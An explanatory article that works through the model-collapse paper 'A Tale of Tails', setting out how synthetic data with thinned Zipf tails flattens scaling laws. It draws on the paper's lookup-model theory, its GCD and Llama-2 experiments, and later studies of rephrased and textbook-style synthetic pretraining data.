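# "A Tale of Tails": how synthetic data changes neural scaling laws

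## What does the paper claim, and what does one need to know to follow it?

Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generated, contains less of the rare material found in real data. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model trained only on synthetic data therefore improves up to a point and then stops, however much more synthetic data it gets. A model trained on real data would keep improving at a steady, predictable rate.

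The five authors worked at New York University, Peking University and Meta's research laboratory FAIR. They posted the paper on 10 February 2024, revised it on 31 May and presented it in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna. Most of the paper is mathematics about idealised learners, but they also tested the theory on transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) that compute greatest common divisors, and on the language model Llama-2.

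### Scaling laws and Zipf's law

A scaling law describes how test error falls as a power of the amount of training data, the size of the model or the computing power used for training. For data, the error is proportional to T^(-c), where T is the number of training samples and c is a fixed exponent. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line sloping downwards, and c sets its steepness. This error excludes whatever no model could predict, such as the random part of ordinary text. According to Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI put c at about 0.095 for language models. With that exponent, doubling the data reduces the error by about 6%. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) points out that the exponents can change with how the data is prepared.

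Many explanations of scaling laws start from another power law, in the data. In a Zipf distribution, the i-th most common item has probability proportional to i^(-β). Zipf's law originally described words, for which β is close to 1, but an item can also be a fact or a skill. Dohmatob and colleagues assume infinitely many items and β above 1, since otherwise the probabilities would add up to infinity. The many rare items form the tail, and together they can make up a sizeable share of the data.

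The size of this share depends on β. With β = 3/2, a value the paper often uses in its illustrations, items beyond rank 100 make up about 7.6% of the data, compared with 0.6% when β = 2. A larger β therefore means a thinner tail. Dohmatob and colleagues write the opposite at one point ("bigger values of β correspond to longer tails"), but this is a slip and doesn't affect their formula for real data.

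### Sampling settings that thin out rare outputs

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues found that sampling from GPT-2's full distribution gave incoherent text. They blamed the distribution's unreliable tail, tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together received too much probability. Their remedy, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

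Temperature sampling changes the whole distribution. It divides the model's raw scores by the temperature, τ, before converting them into probabilities, which is the same as raising every probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps the first three and removes the 5% token. A temperature of 0.5 keeps all four, but the rarest falls from 5% to 0.7% while the most likely rises from 50% to 68%. On a Zipf distribution, a temperature of τ changes the exponent from β to β/τ, so τ = 0.9 raises an exponent of 1.5 to about 1.67 and thins the tail. Dohmatob and colleagues derive this formula but then attribute the thinning to temperatures above 1, when it occurs at temperatures below 1.

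Such settings are common. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) reports that default temperatures usually lie between 0.6 and 1.0. La Rosa found 0.6 in the configuration file of a Llama 3.1 model and 1.0 in the documentation of OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces. At a temperature of 1.0 with no top-p limit, sampling removes nothing, so any loss of rare outputs has to come from the model itself.

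### Model collapse before this paper

*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) had already described one such loss, called model collapse, which occurs when each model learns from the output of the one before it. Early in the collapse, the models lose information about the tails of the original distribution. Later they converge on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with very little variety.

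Their simplest case involves no neural network. One draws M samples from a distribution, uses the observed frequencies as the next distribution, and repeats. An item with probability below 1/M appears less than once per round on average, so it will probably drop out soon. Once an item is missing from a sample, it cannot return, because its probability is now zero. Items keep disappearing until only one is left. Finite sampling is enough to cause this, even when every model reproduces its training data perfectly.

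Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on its own output for several generations. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. As Dohmatob and colleagues note, the text was generated with beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences. The generation method itself therefore discarded unusual text, which makes the experiment weaker evidence for the sampling argument than it looks.

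This earlier work studied how models change over successive generations. Dohmatob and colleagues instead asked how the error of a model trained on synthetic text changes as the dataset grows. This question applies even after one generation, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to produce more synthetic text. They use "model collapse" to mean a lost or worsened scaling law, rather than the late stage that Shumailov and colleagues described. They cite a 2023 study by Fan and colleagues that had already observed worse scaling laws with synthetic images, and they claim novelty for combining a theory of the changed curve with experiments.

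### Hutter's lookup model

Dohmatob and colleagues needed a learner simple enough to calculate with, and took one from Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021). Hutter was looking for the simplest model that produces a power law with an exponent as small as the measured ones. Models with a fixed, finite number of parameters typically give exponents of 1/2 or 1, which are too large, so Hutter allowed infinitely many items, each with one correct label. Dębowski had described the same kind of data source years earlier as the Santa Fe process. The learner is a lookup table that stores every item and label in its training sample, returns the stored label when the item comes up again, and fails on everything else.

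Take an item of probability p. One random sample misses it with probability 1 − p, and T independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^T, which is close to e^(-pT) when p is small. The test error is the chance that a new item drawn from the real distribution is one that the table lacks:

E(T) = sum over all items of p × (1 − p)^T

The factor (1 − p)^T is the chance that the sample misses an item of probability p. This chance is about 1 in 22,000 if the item's expected number of appearances, pT, is ten, 37% if it is one, and 90% if it is a tenth. So the table holds nearly all items with p well above 1/T and hardly any with p well below it. Since p falls with rank i as i^(-β), the boundary lies at a rank of about T^(1/β).

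What remains is to add up the probability of everything beyond that boundary. The sum of i^(-β) over all ranks above k is proportional to k^(-(β − 1)). Putting T^(1/β) in place of k gives

E(T) ∝ T^(-c), with c = 1 − 1/β

Treating a gradual switch as a sharp one changes the result only by a constant factor and leaves the exponent the same. Replacing the sum with the integral of x^(-β) e^(-T x^(-β)) and substituting u = T x^(-β) gives T^(-c)/β times the integral of u^(-1/β) e^(-u), which approaches a fixed number as T grows.

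For β = 3/2 the law gives c = 1/3, so reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times the data. With the constants included, the error is about 9.4% with 1,000 samples and 0.94% with a million. Over that range, the boundary moves from a rank on the order of 100 to one on the order of 10,000. These figures and those in the table are calculated from the formulas and do not appear in the paper.

| β | Share of real data beyond rank 100 | c | Extra data for a tenfold lower error |
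|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 60% | 0.09 | 100 billion times |
| 1.24 | 29% | 0.19 | about 150,000 times |
| 1.5 | 7.6% | 0.33 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.50 | 100 times |

A thick tail makes learning slow because each new sample is likely to repeat something common, so most of the remaining improvement comes from learning rare items. The paper's argument about synthetic data depends on this, because training on the output of a generator that never produces those items can't add them to the lookup table.

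### Items as skills

The lookup model is plainly too simple to describe language if its items are words. Seeing a word once is not enough to master it, and the exponents do not fit well either. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) reports word-frequency exponents below 1 for two standard text collections, OpenWebText2 and WikiText-2, whereas the law above needs β above 1.

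Dohmatob and colleagues point to another reading, in which an item is a skill. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that predicting text requires many separate pieces of knowledge and ability, called quanta. In their model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, it learns the most frequently used skills first, and the frequencies of use follow a power law. The network learns a skill after some fixed number of relevant examples, rather than after seeing it once. This threshold changes the constant in the scaling law but leaves c at 1 − 1/β.

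They then built a task for which these assumptions hold. It had 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even, and the subtask frequencies followed a Zipf distribution with exponent 1.4. Small networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, but the average error over all subtasks fell smoothly, close to the predicted power law. A smooth scaling curve can therefore result from hundreds of abrupt gains. If the curve flattens early, the model lacks the skills it would have learned next, which is how Dohmatob and colleagues connect lost scaling with lost abilities.

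Real language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues tracked the error on individual tokens across the Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes. For most tokens, the error fell at several sizes instead of dropping once, and they concluded that most predictions probably draw on several skills. Their two estimates of β also agree only loosely. Error fell with model size at an exponent of 0.083, which in their theory implies a β of about 1.08, but their direct estimate from the skills they identified was about 1.24. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) quotes the second figure and found nearly the same exponent in the frequencies of 65,026 scholarly concepts.

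With β = 1.24, the lookup law predicts a c of about 0.19, roughly twice the 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Dębowski finds the same gap from the entropy of text, though the two estimates he compares come from collections of very different sizes. By contrast, the skills model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, according to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025). So the theory gives a plausible reason for a power law, but its exponents are not reliable forecasts for a particular language model.

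Researchers still use this account of scaling. In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) picture learning as a boundary that advances through a Zipf-ranked list of patterns, and they derive the exponent 1 − 1/β for data. They also correctly state that a larger β means a lighter tail and faster improvement. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the skills version to motivate a scaling law for training when text is scarce.

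This explanation has competitors. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict data exponents by measuring how quickly the correlation between tokens in text fades with distance and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows. Their predictions use no fitted parameters and closely match the curves of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained from scratch on two datasets. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) describes power laws in the data as the mainstream explanation, but contrasts this with a newer view in which scaling laws arise without them and the exponents hardly depend on the details of the data. If that view is right for large language models, thinning the tail of the training data need not change the exponent.

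## Why would synthetic data stop a scaling law?

Synthetic data stop helping a lookup model sooner when their generator has lost more of the tail. Dohmatob and colleagues analyse tail cutting, in which synthetic data contain only the k most frequent items, and tail narrowing, in which the rare items remain but become rarer.

### How a generator loses its tail

Top-p sampling is designed to cut the tail. Applied directly to a Zipf distribution with β = 3/2, p = 0.9 would keep the 59 most common items and drop the rest, which make up 10% of real data. But language models apply top-p to one token at a time, and a word that is rare overall may be the obvious choice in a particular sentence, so the loss is less clear-cut. In simulated sequences of 100 tokens, Dohmatob and colleagues found that cutting each token's distribution had an effect on whole sequences more like narrowing the tail than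 cutting it off.

Finite sampling cuts the tail without anyone intending it. Suppose the generator is just a table of frequencies from T0 real samples. Like a lookup model trained on the same samples, it covers items up to a rank of about

k ≈ T0^(1/β)

With β = 3/2, a generator trained on 31,600 samples has a cutoff near rank 1,000, leaving out constant factors.

This cutoff is gradual and comes from chance, not from systematic pressure against rare items. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows that resampling leaves an item's expected frequency unchanged. An item expected to appear 0.1 times in the sample is usually missing, but when it does appear, its sample frequency is at least ten times its true probability. Neural networks give even unseen items some probability, so the frequency table overstates the loss of rare items. But a generator that has never seen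 an item is unlikely to label it correctly.

### The plateau

Now train a new lookup model on T synthetic samples and test it on real data. It fails on every item beyond rank k, because none of them ever appear, and their share of real data is proportional to k^(-(β − 1)). It also fails on items within the first k that its sample happened to miss. This second part falls as T^(-c), with c = 1 − 1/β, just as it does for real data, until the table holds nearly all k items. After that it quickly goes to zero. Adding the two parts gives Theorem 2.1 of *A Tale of Tails*:

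E(T) ≍ T^(-c) + k^(-(β − 1))

The sign ≍ means the two sides agree up to constant factors when T and k are large. The two terms are equal at T = k^β. The error falls as it would with real data until T reaches that size, then stays flat. With β = 3/2 and k = 1,000, the plateau starts near 31,600 samples, at an error of order 0.03.

If finite sampling set the cutoff, then k^β is simply T0, and the formula becomes Corollary 2.2:

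E(T) ≍ T^(-c) + T0^(-c)

The plateau begins when the synthetic dataset is about as large as the real dataset used to train the generator. This happens because a lookup model trained on synthetic data can only store items that the generator's own table contains, so at best it matches the generator. A generator trained on 31,600 real samples has an error of about 3.0%, and a lookup model trained on its output cannot get below that, however much output it uses.

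For a generator trained on trillions of tokens, finite sampling alone would cause a plateau only after a very large number of samples. Deliberately cutting the tail can make the plateau start much earlier. In the example where top-p sampling keeps 59 items, it starts at around 450 samples and an error of 10%.

### Tail narrowing

When the tail narrows, the synthetic data follow a Zipf distribution with a larger exponent, β'. After T samples, the table holds items up to a rank of about T^(1/β') rather than T^(1/β). The test still uses real data, in which the share beyond that rank is

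E(T) ∝ T^(-(β − 1)/β')

Error keeps falling here as data grows, but more slowly. With β = 1.5, a temperature of 0.9 (β' = 1.67) lowers the scaling exponent from 0.33 to 0.30, so a tenfold reduction in error takes about 2,150 times the data instead of 1,000 times.

Corollary 2.3, which gives this formula, states the condition backwards. It puts β' between 1 and β, but an exponent in that range would mean a thicker tail and faster learning than with real data. The tail narrows only when β' is greater than β, which is the harmful case in the paper's later theorem on mixed data. The paper's remark on temperature contains the same kind of reversal.

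With the signs corrected, the formula implies that a temperature of 1.1 would lower the exponent to 1.36 and raise the rate to 0.37, making synthetic data better than real data. This holds only if the generator knows every rare item and labels it correctly, but many of a real language model's unlikely outputs are errors.

The table compares the test errors of lookup models for β = 3/2. The figures, which include the constants, follow from the formulas above and do not appear in the paper.

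| Training samples | Real data | Tail cut at rank 1,000 | Tail narrowed to β' = 1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4% | 9.3% | 10.8% |
| 31,600 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| 1 million | 0.94% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| 10 million | 0.44% | 2.4% | 0.68% |

Up to about 30,000 samples, data with a cut tail are almost as good as real data. At 1,000 samples they are marginally better, because they include no items beyond rank 1,000. An experiment that stopped at these sample sizes would show no sign of the plateau. Narrowing does more damage than cutting the tail at first, but far less by 10 million samples.

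Measurements of generated text show signs of both. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared word frequencies in human and generated text across nine datasets. Eight paired human documents with Llama 3 rewrites, and the ninth paired human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. In all nine, frequencies beyond the 2,000 most common words fell more steeply in the generated text. The exponent was 1.65 for human text and 1.85 for generated text in the most affected dataset, and 1.45 and 1.50 in the least affected. If the exponents from the most affected dataset applied to a lookup model's items, reducing the error tenfold would take about 720 times the data instead of 350.

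Repeated training looks more like cutting the tail than narrowing it. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the number of distinct words Llama-2 used fell by half over ten generations, from 28,412 to 14,209. The Zipf exponent fell from 1.07 to 0.82, whereas narrowing would have raised it. Both studies counted words, so facts or skills may not disappear in the same way.

### Random outcomes and limited memory

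In the lookup model, every item has one correct label, but in text many words can follow a given word. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore analysed a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. The possible next tokens follow a Zipf distribution, ranked differently for each preceding token. The learner estimates these distributions by counting, and its error is the average distance between the estimated and true distributions.

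With real data, the error again falls as T^(-c), except that c can't exceed 1/2. If the synthetic data contain only the k likeliest next tokens in each context, Theorem 4.2 gives

E(T) ≍ T^(-c) + k^(-βc)

For β below 2, this is the same law as before. For β above 2, the theorem's upper bound still holds, but its second term overestimates the error. With unlimited data, the only error comes from the missing tokens, whose total probability is proportional to k^(-(β − 1)), which is smaller than k^(-β/2).

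The other extension limits the model's memory. It uses an associative memory that Cabannes and colleagues proposed in 2023, which stores all its associations in one matrix with d rows and d columns. When d is small, the stored items interfere with one another. Theorem 5.1 adds a term for this:

E ≍ T^(-c) + d^(-c_q) + k^(-(β − 1))

The exponent c_q depends on how the model weights the items it stores. For β = 3/2, it is 1/6 if the weights are proportional to each item's frequency, and 1/2 if all the items seen get equal weight. Ignoring constants, reducing the memory term to 0.03 requires d to be about a billion in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Because the three terms are added together, a larger model does not reduce the error from items missing from its training data.

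### Several generations

Dohmatob and colleagues next consider a chain of n generations. Each generator trains on T0 samples from the one before, and all earlier data disappear. They repeat the one-generation argument n times and add one loss per generation:

E(T) ≍ T^(-c) + n × T0^(-c)

If T equals T0, the error is n + 1 times the error real data would give. By Theorem 2.4, which is labeled informal, model collapse occurs only if n is much larger than (T0/T)^c. In the running example, ten generations would raise the plateau from about 0.03 to 0.3.

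*A Tale of Tails* compares the factor n to a result for linear regression. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024) proved in *Model Collapse Demystified* that the error in that setting grows in proportion to the number of generations, because each generation adds independent noise to the labels.

For lookup models, n × T0^(-c) overstates how fast the loss grows with n. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates the chance that an item survives repeated resampling. An item with λ expected appearances in the first sample survives n rounds with a probability of about 1 − e^(-λg), where g lies between 1/n and 3/n. So n rounds lose roughly as much as a single round with a sample about n times smaller. Replacing T0 with T0/n gives a loss of n^c × T0^(-c).

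With the exact values of g, ten generations raise the plateau in the example from 3.0% to about 5.4%. This calculation combines the two papers and appears in neither. The increase is smaller than the paper's formula gives because an item's expected frequency stays the same while some items vanish, so the remaining items become more frequent on average and harder to lose. The paper's formula is therefore an upper bound, and it places the threshold for collapse too early. If T0 is 1,000 times T, the threshold is about ten generations by the paper's formula but on the order of 1,000 by this calculation.

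The paper's simulations also suggest that finite sampling does limited harm. They used bigram models, with 100,000 real samples for the first generation and up to a million synthetic samples for later ones. "A Tale of Tails" describes the resulting collapse as mild. The collapse became much stronger with top-p sampling at 0.9 or a temperature of 0.9.

### Replacing data or accumulating it

All these results for several generations assume that each generation's data replace the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that data on the internet accumulate instead, so that old human text remains available next to new synthetic text. They took the regression setting from *Model Collapse Demystified* and kept all the earlier data. With replacement, the error after n rounds of fitting is n times the error after the first. With accumulation,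 it is only

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times that error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The i-th round contributes just 1/i of the accumulated data, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error.

They also trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Test loss rose from generation to generation when synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when they were added to it. The size of the dataset doesn't explain this, because purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate still made the models worse, though more slowly. Accumulating data worked less well for a model that generated faces. Its error still rose slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

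Later work has refined the regression result. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that the error stays bounded with probability one, not just on average. In the statistical model of *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), the error under accumulation also has a limit, but eventually rises towards it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds a condition for pipelines that select the relevant variables before fitting a model. If the selection step drops a variable that matters, that variable is lost before accumulation can help.

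Whether accumulation prevents collapse depends on how "collapse" is defined. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for an error that grows without limit over the generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it for a change in the scaling law.

In the lookup model, error can stay bounded and still stop improving with more data. If one keeps the original 31,600 real samples and adds the output of every later generation, the table keeps all its items but gains no new ones, because no generator in the chain has information beyond the original sample. The error therefore stays at 3.0% however many generations are added. Gerstgrasser and colleagues would predict the bound, and Dohmatob and colleagues would predict the lack of improvement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues accept the latter in their appendix,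 where they write that no amount of synthetic data alone can restore the original scaling law. Their objection applies to the factor n, not to the plateau after one generation, which involves no recursion.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object that collapse would take far too long to matter. Repeatedly resampling from a table of frequencies eventually leaves only one item, and the expected number of rounds this takes is proportional to the sample size times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original distribution. Given about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimate that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse.

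However, that is the time until only one item remains, and rare items disappear much earlier. According to Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that appeared 100 times in the original data has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations, while a word that appeared once has about a 16% chance of surviving ten. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves expect some of the real tail to be lost, though they say it is unclear how much and how quickly, and they think scaling laws could change.

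Aggregate figures can also hide such losses. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator for six rounds on small mixtures of real and synthetic pictures of clothing and accessories. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

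## Do trained transformers behave as the theory predicts?

Unlike a lookup model, which fails on anything it has not stored, a transformer can learn a rule and apply it to new cases, so it might do better than the data it learns from. Dohmatob and colleagues first tested this on finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers, a task whose answers are easy to check.

### How 13 GCDs give 85% accuracy

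The task comes from *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) by Charton, one of the five authors. Charton trained four-layer transformers on random pairs of numbers between one and a million. The networks read the digits of both numbers and output the digits of their GCD.

Which GCDs the model learns depends on the number base. In base 10, you can tell from a number's last digits whether 2, 4, 5 or 25 divides it, but not whether 3 or 7 does. Charton's base-10 model got only 13 of the GCDs from 1 to 100 right: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. For any other GCD, it gave the largest number on this list that divides the correct answer, so it answered 5 instead of 15 and 1 instead of 7.

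The model still got 84.7% of random pairs right, because small GCDs are far more common than large ones. Two random numbers have a GCD of k with probability 6/(π²k²), which is a Zipf distribution with β = 2. The probability is 61% for a GCD of 1, 15% for 2 and 0.006% for 100. Together, the 13 GCDs cover about 84% of pairs.

Dohmatob and colleagues report the same two figures for their own base-10 model, but a caption wrongly describes the accuracy as measured on a test set in which every GCD is equally common. On such a test set, 13 correct GCDs out of 100 would give 13%, not 85%. Their main text correctly describes the accuracy as the share of random pairs the model gets right.

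### Training on the model's answers

For the new experiment, the researchers trained a transformer in each of six bases on about 300 million correct GCD examples. (One figure caption gives 300,000, which is a mistake.) These models, the generators, then answered new random pairs. New transformers with the same architecture learned either from the generators' answers or from correct ones. The table shows how many GCDs up to 100 they got right.

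| Base | Generator | Synthetic, 60 million examples | Correct, 60 million | Synthetic, 1 billion | Correct, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 31 |
| 420 | 38 | 38 | 34 | 38 | 40 |
| 1000 | 22 | 22 | 13 | 22 | 33 |
| 2017 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 2023 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 4913 | 17 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 31 |

After 60 million examples, models trained on synthetic data got more GCDs right than models trained on correct answers in four bases, and the two groups were level in the other two bases. Dohmatob and colleagues think the generator's answers are easier to learn because they smooth away the hard cases. By a billion examples, every model trained on synthetic data got exactly as many GCDs right as its generator, while the models trained on correct answers got more. The difference was large in most bases but only two GCDs in base 420.

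The authors call this the "un-learning" of skills, where a skill is a group of GCDs that a model learns together. The word is misleading, because the models never learn these skills in the first place, though they would have learned them from correct data.

Models learn such skills in bursts. In one of Charton's runs in base 1000, the model could recognise 13 GCDs when its training loss went flat for 100 epochs, or about 30 million examples. Within five more epochs it learned to recognise a GCD of 3, and soon afterwards the multiples of 3, which brought the total to 22. Charton trained only on correct answers, so a plateau alone does not prove that a model has stopped learning for good. There is more reason to think it has when the data is synthetic, because a generator that never answers 3 provides no examples of that answer.

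The lookup model predicts that the plateau starts at about the size of the generator's training set, which here was 300 million examples. In four of the six bases, it started earlier, with the new models catching up to their generators by 60 million examples. Bases 2023 and 4913 roughly fit the prediction, since the new models were still behind their generators at 90 million.

### Wrong labels instead of missing items

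In the theory, synthetic data lack rare items. In this experiment nothing is missing from the inputs: the pairs are random, so every GCD comes up as often as in real data. The generator simply labels some of them wrongly. The GCD of 210 and 140 is 70, for example, but the base-10 generator answers 10. By the rule Charton found, about 16% of its answers are wrong, and it answers 1 for 72% of pairs instead of 61%. (These two figures are calculated here and do not appear in either paper.)

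Dohmatob and colleagues acknowledge the difference and point to their bigram model, in which the inputs keep their real frequencies and the errors are in the outputs. For a model trained only on synthetic data, a wrong label and a missing item lead to the same test error. Their effects differ once real data are added, because wrong labels then contradict correct ones.

Wrong labels also make the plateau weaker evidence for the theory. The generator's mistakes are consistent, so a transformer that learned its training data perfectly would repeat all of them. Its accuracy would stop improving at the generator's level whether the mistakes were on rare or common cases. The experiment confirms that scaling stops, but doesn't show that a thinner tail is the reason.

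Rarity alone does not explain which GCDs are missing. The base-10 generator never learned the GCD 3, which occurs in 6.8% of pairs, but it did learn 100, which is about a thousand times rarer. Charton's other experiments also suggest that rarity is only one obstacle. Training on more examples of rare GCDs raised the best result in base 10,000 from 22 to 62, but helped models learn new primes or their powers in only a minority of bases. Training on more pairs of small numbers, without changing how often each GCD occurred, raised the result in base 10 from 13 to 48.

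### Llama-2 on Wikipedia text

For language, Dohmatob and colleagues first checked whether generated text has a thinner tail. They used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so unusual text scores high. They had the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 complete passages from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, at several temperatures and top-p settings, and compared the perplexity of the completions with that of the original text. They found that the tail was both cut off and narrowed.

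In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found the same in text written largely from scratch. They compared human text with Cosmopedia, a large collection of synthetic textbook-style material. Under Llama 3, human text had perplexities from 1 to over 100, while most of the synthetic text was below 14. Part of this difference may come from genre, since textbooks are more uniform than the web.

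Switching off top-p and similar limits does not necessarily restore the real tail. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) found that doing so with GPT-2 reduced the narrowing but produced a long tail of incoherent text. As in the GCD task, the model produced rare cases but got them wrong.

Dohmatob and colleagues then tested what such text does to a model trained on it. They cut Wikitext-103 into about 2.2 million overlapping chunks of 128 tokens and fine-tuned Llama-2 on them. They then prompted this model with the first 96 tokens of each chunk and had it generate the last 32, with a temperature of 0.9 and top-p of 0.9. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama-2 on these generated endings, used it to generate the next set, and repeated this for several generations.

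Each model trained only on the 32-token endings, because the real prompt of one chunk contained the real ending of the chunk before. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added parameters, here about 4 million, or 0.062% of the total.

"A Tale of Tails" plots test loss against the amount of fine-tuning data. With real endings, the loss kept falling. The first generation of synthetic endings still helped, but less, and the second was markedly less useful. The paper concludes that the collapse is even more pronounced here than in its simpler models.

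This is a narrow test of how language models scale, because it covers one corpus and only fine-tuning. Every model began with what Llama-2 had already learned in pre-training, its original training on a huge amount of text. "A Tale of Tails" did not train models from scratch because even the fine-tuning experiments took weeks. Real prompts also kept each generation on the subjects of the original articles, whereas models that write freely could drift away from them.

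The sampling settings also make the results harder to interpret. Setting both temperature and top-p to 0.9 thins the tail by design, and the effect compounds over generations. If each model reproduced the distribution of its training data perfectly, two generations at a temperature of 0.9 would be equivalent to one at 0.81, even before top-p removes any tokens. The test loss heavily penalises a model for giving very low probability to a token that occurs, so a model trained on thinned text can score worse without having lost any facts.

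### Training from scratch on synthetic text

Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, from scratch on 50 billion tokens of human text, synthetic text from Cosmopedia, or a mixture of the two. They then tested it on 22 kinds of real text. Results generally worsened as the synthetic share grew. Perplexity on Wikipedia was 24 after training on only human text and 46 after training on only synthetic text. On the proceedings of the European Parliament it rose from 31 to 130, but the proceedings are in many languages, so the thin tail of the synthetic data doesn't explain the whole increase.

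In a much larger study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of synthetic text separately with unfiltered web text. They trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model either rephrased web pages, as articles or as questions and answers, or wrote textbooks on subjects taken from web pages. All the synthetic text came from a single generation.

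Rephrased text alone was about as good as web text, with no sign of degradation as the dataset grew. A mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text was much better, and with large datasets it reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%.

Textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss than web text. Kang and colleagues consider this largely consistent with collapse theory, but it only partly matches *A Tale of Tails*. In the lookup model, data with a cut tail does well at first and falls behind later. The textbooks, however, did worst with small datasets, and a mix with one-third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens. In the fitted curves, the lowest loss textbooks could reach is below that of web text. The textbooks were therefore worse data, but the study doesn't show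 that they hit the predicted plateau.

The favourable results for rephrasing also have limits. Kang and colleagues had only 100 billion tokens of each rephrased type, so they could not check their forecasts for purely rephrased data at 200 billion tokens. Their fits also suggest that larger models would do worse on rephrased text alone than on web text. The baseline was unfiltered web text, which is easy to beat.

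In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on eight existing datasets and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. The average was 13.8 for the best filtered web text, 13.5 for each of two collections of rephrased web text, and 10.3 for Cosmopedia. This ranking agrees with Kang and colleagues', but each model was trained on only 21 billion tokens, too few to reveal a late plateau.

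### Why rephrasing may be different

When a model rephrases a page, the facts come from the page. In one example from Kang and colleagues, an advertisement for a Porsche part was rewritten as an article that kept the model years, the two finishes and the two-week wait for one of them, which a model would be unlikely to produce unprompted. To write a textbook, the generator first turned a web page into an outline and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. Any rare fact missing from the outline had to come from what the generator had learned in training.

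In the lookup model, rephrasing corresponds to copying items from real data instead of drawing them from the generator's distribution. Each new page can add items that the generator never learned, so the generator's cutoff no longer limits the dataset. The Llama-2 experiment was closer to the textbooks in this respect, because although its prompts were real, a model generated the endings used for training.

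This only works if the copy is accurate. The question-and-answer version of the Porsche advertisement wrongly gives the stock part "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) found that when a small model, with about a billion parameters, turned documents into questions and answers or similar formats, only 35% of its outputs were faithful to the source. Its plain rephrasings also lacked the long tail of the originals.

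Yu and Xiong then trained the generator with rewards for text quality, faithfulness and usefulness to the model being trained. The share of faithful rephrasings rose to 96%, and their perplexity came much closer to that of real text but did not quite match it. Adding the synthetic text to a small real corpus closed 79% of the gap between repeating that corpus and having fresh real text. Without the faithfulness reward, it closed 39%. Text quality matters too, since dropping the quality reward did even more harm.

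### More text from the same sources

If new information comes from the sources, repeatedly rephrasing the same documents should eventually stop helping. SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens from the company Pleias, comes close to testing this. Its generators worked from only 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few thousand other documents, and wrote about each passage 100 times.

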